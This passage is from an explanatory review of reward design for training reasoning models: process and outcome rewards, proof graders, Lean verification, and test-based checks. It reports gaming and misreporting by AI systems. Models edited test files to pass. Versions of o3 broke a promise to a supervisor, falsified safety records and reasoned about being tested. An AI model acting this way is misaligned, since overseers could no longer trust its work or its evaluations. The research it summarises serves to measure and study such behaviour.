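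Results with a 7-billion-parameter solver were mixed. PROGRS scored highest on MATH-500, with 81.5% against 77.3% for the better baseline, but that baseline led on AMC 2023, 66.0% to 57.0%. These figures measure accuracy, and nobody checked whether the right answers had fewer errors in their reasoning traces. The comparison of computation also left out most of what was needed to score every step.

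*VeriGate* uses the outcome reward and the process model's step scores separately. It applies ordinary GRPO, without the step scores, when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the step scores only when every answer is wrong and GRPO would have no training signal. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, and the algorithm compares these sums across the group.

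After training on MATH, *VeriGate* beat ordinary GRPO by a reported 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks, which exaggerates small changes from a low base. For the larger model, solving one more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems raised accuracy from 6.67% to 10%, which counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy across the benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model and beat *VeriGate* on MATH-500.

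Without the gate, though, the smaller model's score on MATH-500 fell from 41.6% to 34.0%. The paper also proves that shifting or rescaling all the summed scores for a problem doesn't change the updates. This protects against a reward model whose scores are uniformly too high, but not against padding, because an extra step with a positive score raises the sums only for the steps before it. The sums also favour early steps. Three steps that each score 0.9 have sums of 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so in a group of such solutions the first step gets a positive advantage and the last a negative one, although all three are equally good.

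*VeriGate* includes a test of reasoning quality, but it uses another process reward model, Math-Shepherd's, to score the steps. The model trained directly on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the process reward model used to train it and only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's. The *VeriGate* model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This is good evidence of less reward hacking but weaker evidence of sound steps, because Math-Shepherd's model was trained on labels for promising steps, not valid ones. Both models also got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison.

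### When researchers looked at the steps

Researchers rarely have people check a model's reasoning steps after training. When Uesato and colleagues did, step rewards led to about as many trace errors as an answer reward combined with human examples.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process, outcome and mixed rewards in July 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. There was no process reward model to fool. A program compared the numbers in each step with those in a reference solution, and the process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and judged the validity of the reasoning on 45:

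| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| Half process, half outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. The paper's own results contradict its abstract, which states that this reward also made the steps more valid than the outcome reward did. With the process reward, the model's solutions differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome reward, and often contradicted themselves. The process reward didn't measure validity either, because a step can match a number in the reference solution without following from the step before it.

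Mixing in a small outcome reward seems to have helped a great deal, but each result comes from a single training run, and the best mixture and the untrained model differ by only two solutions on 45 questions. On the same questions, 64% of the process-only model's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model. This is hard to explain, because the process-only model was the one trained to produce matching steps.

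## Can a reward grade the whole argument?

A reward can grade the whole argument, so that a lucky answer doesn't make up for bad reasoning, but how well this works depends on the grader. In formal mathematics, a program can check every step. Elsewhere, the grader is usually a language model or an incomplete set of tests, and an unsound argument can pass either.

### Training a model to grade proofs

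In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, because a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning and many proof problems have no final answer to check.

They began by training a proof grader. This is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults and gives a score:

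- 1: the proof is complete and rigorous, and justifies every step.
- 0.5: the logic is sound overall, but there are minor errors or missing details.
- 0: the proof has a fatal error or a serious gap.

For training data, they collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had an existing model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The grader then learned by reinforcement learning. As long as its output had the right format, its reward was

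1 − |grader's score − mathematicians' score|

A reward for matching mathematicians' scores is an outcome reward, so a grader can earn it with faulty reasoning. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its seventh step, so the mathematicians give it 0. A grader that misses the gap but reports a nonexistent error in the third step also gives it 0 and earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the faults the grader reports exist and whether they justify the score it gave. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the grader's analyses. They then multiplied the grader's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a grader that reports only nonexistent faults should get no reward.

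On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The grader's scores were no more accurate than before, so testing the scores alone would not have shown this improvement. But the meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and the reward, so some of the rise may come from analyses that it rates more highly but that are no better. Ratings by mathematicians would be better evidence.

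The meta-verifier's instructions also tell it to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It therefore catches invented faults but not missed ones, which the reward for an accurate score has to discourage. Its own training rewarded it for matching the mathematicians' ratings, so it too could give the right rating for the wrong reasons. The case for stopping at two levels is that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

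As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by generating many analyses of each new proof and having the meta-verifier check the reported faults several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a score of 1. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but if every analysis missed a fault, the next grader would be trained to accept a flawed proof.

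### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

When a model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore made honesty part of the proof writer's reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is

(1 − |model's own score − grader's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

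The table assumes that the format is right and the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-assessment:

| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Failed | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A failed proof that the model presents as sound earns nothing, whereas admitting the failure earns 0.24. Suppose a proof is sound with probability p and otherwise a complete failure. Claiming success adds 0.24p to the expected reward, and admitting failure adds 0.24(1 − p), so claiming success is better whenever p is above one half, even if the model is not certain that the proof is sound.

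To earn the full 0.24 for admitting failure, the model must also name a real fault. If it could name one in only half of its failed proofs, and earned nothing for the rest, it would earn more on average by claiming success whenever p is above one third. The reward can therefore favour claiming that a proof is sound when the proof is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Contest results

Mathematicians graded the model's best proofs from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), and the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates.

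| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score is 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, writing 512 new proofs per round, until one passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues didn't give the same amount of search to a model trained only on final answers, so it isn't clear how much of the success is due to the reward. Their model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts at 91 easier problems, but they marked those proofs with their own grader, which the model had been trained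 to score well on.

The model's reports of its own failures are more direct evidence that the reward worked. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, whereas the models that Petrov and colleagues tested on the 2025 USAMO almost always reported success.

### When a program checks the proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The person writing a proof states the theorem formally, then applies commands called tactics, which change the list of known facts and remaining goals. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Answer D to 17 × 24 ends with the right result, but Lean would reject it at the first line, which is false.

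When a model writes its proofs in Lean, an outcome reward also depends on the steps, because the proof is the outcome and Lean accepts it only if every step is valid. But Lean doesn't check the thinking that led to the proof. A model could write pages of confused notes followed by a valid proof and still earn the full reward.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this kind of reward, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). AlphaProof receives −1 for every tactic until it completes the proof or runs out of time, so it does best by finding a short proof. If a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts, so parts that need five and three tactics give −5 rather than −8.

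AlphaProof needed extensive preparation before it could learn from this reward. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human proofs. For reinforcement learning, a language model translated roughly a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal ones. Even a poor translation was useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

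Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof has a built-in search procedure, and the reward improved the network that guides the search. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems using 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with vastly more search.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver-medal score after several days of computation. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof can train on simpler or more general variants of that problem. On two benchmarks, this raised its success rate 15 percentage points above what it achieved with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. The result fits the chain-puzzle experiments, where easier problems helped if they required the same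 skill.

Lean can also reward individual steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* scores the steps before the first error in a failed proof differently from the error and everything after it. After this training, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 59.2% of the miniF2F benchmark in 64 attempts, up from 56.7%, but didn't improve on ProofNet. The gains may be small because a valid step doesn't always help complete the proof. Scores based on the chance of a right answer have the opposite defect, since they can reward a false step that is likely to lead to the right answer.

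Systems that write Lean proofs have improved quickly. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two of them had solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition by April 2026. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

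The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. As Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The checks covered four questions:

- Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it?
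- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

A person still has to judge the first question, because a perfect proof of the wrong statement would pass the other three. The same is true when the reward is based on Lean.

The checks also don't cover how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, which would be just as valid if they had found it by accident. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

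On the day of the certification, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person in ordinary prose. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. One real fault is enough to refute a proof, but a reader who finds none may have missed something.

### Checks that can only reject

Many practical checks have this limitation. A computer program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may have bugs that the tests don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much a pass was worth for solutions by Qwen3-4B:

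| Benchmark | Check | Wrong solutions caught | Wrong among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic rules | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | The same model as judge | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The TACO tests caught almost as many wrong programs as the other two sets of tests, yet most of the programs that passed were wrong because the model rarely solved TACO problems. The figures imply that of every 1,000 attempts, about 62 were right and 938 were wrong, and the tests would pass about 113 of the wrong ones. Even good tests can reward mostly wrong solutions when a problem is hard enough.

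Xu and colleagues suggest training only on failures, which makes rejected solutions less likely without directly reinforcing those that pass. Across the five benchmarks, their method raised the average share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9%. When the model judged its own maths solutions, it missed seven out of eight wrong ones, which left little useful signal for training. No method gained more than 2.6 percentage points in that setting, even with a larger model.

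Language models are better at comparing solutions than at scoring them separately. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models often give high scores to plausible but wrong solutions, because scores given separately have no common scale. Having the model compare its solutions in pairs, as in a tournament, improved the accuracy of its final choice by up to 10%. But a tournament always has a winner, even when every solution is wrong, so this method is better for ranking arguments than for checking whether any of them is correct.

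### Checking parts of a solution

When a whole argument is hard to check, a program may still be able to check parts of it. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) divide a maths problem into smaller ones and have the model write a short program for each part that needs calculation. Hidden tests then run these programs on other inputs.

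One of their constructed examples asks for a probability that depends on whether a number n is even or odd. A faulty solution treats both cases alike. Its code runs and outputs the solution's stated answer, 6/7, but the right answer is 265/357. Testing the even case exposes the mistake.

The reward gives 1.5 points for a right final answer, up to 1.8 for the tests and other checks on the parts, and smaller amounts for consistency and format. If the final answer is wrong, the points for the parts shrink to a quarter. A wrong answer can then earn at most 1.45 points, which is less than the minimum of 1.60 for a properly formatted right answer.

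The model first learned the required format by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then improved its results on 400 test problems:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.25% | 32.25% |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.50% | 52.25% |

The model solved many more problems after training, but the share of its right answers that passed every check rose only from 75% to 77%. Some of the failures may have been errors in the code's format rather than in the mathematics. Liu and Xie didn't train a model on final answers alone for comparison, so we don't know how much checking the parts helped.

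### Scoring with a rubric

Some tasks, such as writing an essay or reviewing a scientific paper, have no reference answer to compare against and no program that can check the result. For these, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, and have a language model award the points. DeepSeek's three-level proof score is a simple rubric.

Suppose a rubric for reviewing a paper gives two points for a clear layout, three for referring to specific passages and five for identifying a serious flaw. A tidy review that cites passages but invents a flaw could earn all ten points if the judge doesn't check the paper. If the judge checks, the review still earns five for its layout and references. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would prevent good presentation from making up for a false criticism, and DeepSeek's rewards use this approach for format.

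*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains agents to write peer reviews and replies to them, using a reward with several parts. The scores for format and tool use reached their maximum within about 100 training steps, while the score for avoiding invented claims rose much more slowly, over nearly all 800 steps. An early rise in the total reward can therefore reflect better formatting and tool use. Another part of the reward measured how closely the text matched a reference in meaning, so it could penalise a sound criticism that the reference didn't contain.

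### Reasoning about the grader

A model can also try to work out what its grader rewards. With Lean, this needn't make the proof less valid, because satisfying the checker means writing a valid proof. It is more dangerous when the grader has loopholes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files.

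In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to measure this tendency (Højmark, Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

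Their main method compares two copies of the same model. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences because a model might otherwise assume that everyone wants what the grader rewards.

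They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
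| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read the documents. So the change came mainly from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep its promise.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their preferences among those other authorities changed much less, so the later versions weren't simply more responsive to the documents. The method also detected the effect of Redwood's training, which raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one of its two models and from 2 to 15 in the other.

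This is good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to its grader, although it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. It doesn't show that o3 reasoned about the grader instead of the task. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions both wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of their attempts, even though the grader's influence on behaviour had grown.

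In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, an earlier study of the same training run, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did find an increase in such reasoning, in tests of both safety and ability. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the scenario. In safety tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

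Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted the attempts that contained any metagaming and didn't measure how much of the reasoning was about the task. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during this part of training. The model most likely thought about the grader as well as the task. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critic on the forum LessWrong disputes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's interpretation of the transcripts.

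A model can also be aware of the grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

Later training can make a model's written reasoning harder to interpret. In a test where o3 could falsify safety records, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of attempts late in reinforcement learning but in only 2.7% with the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about the grader or only stopped writing about it.
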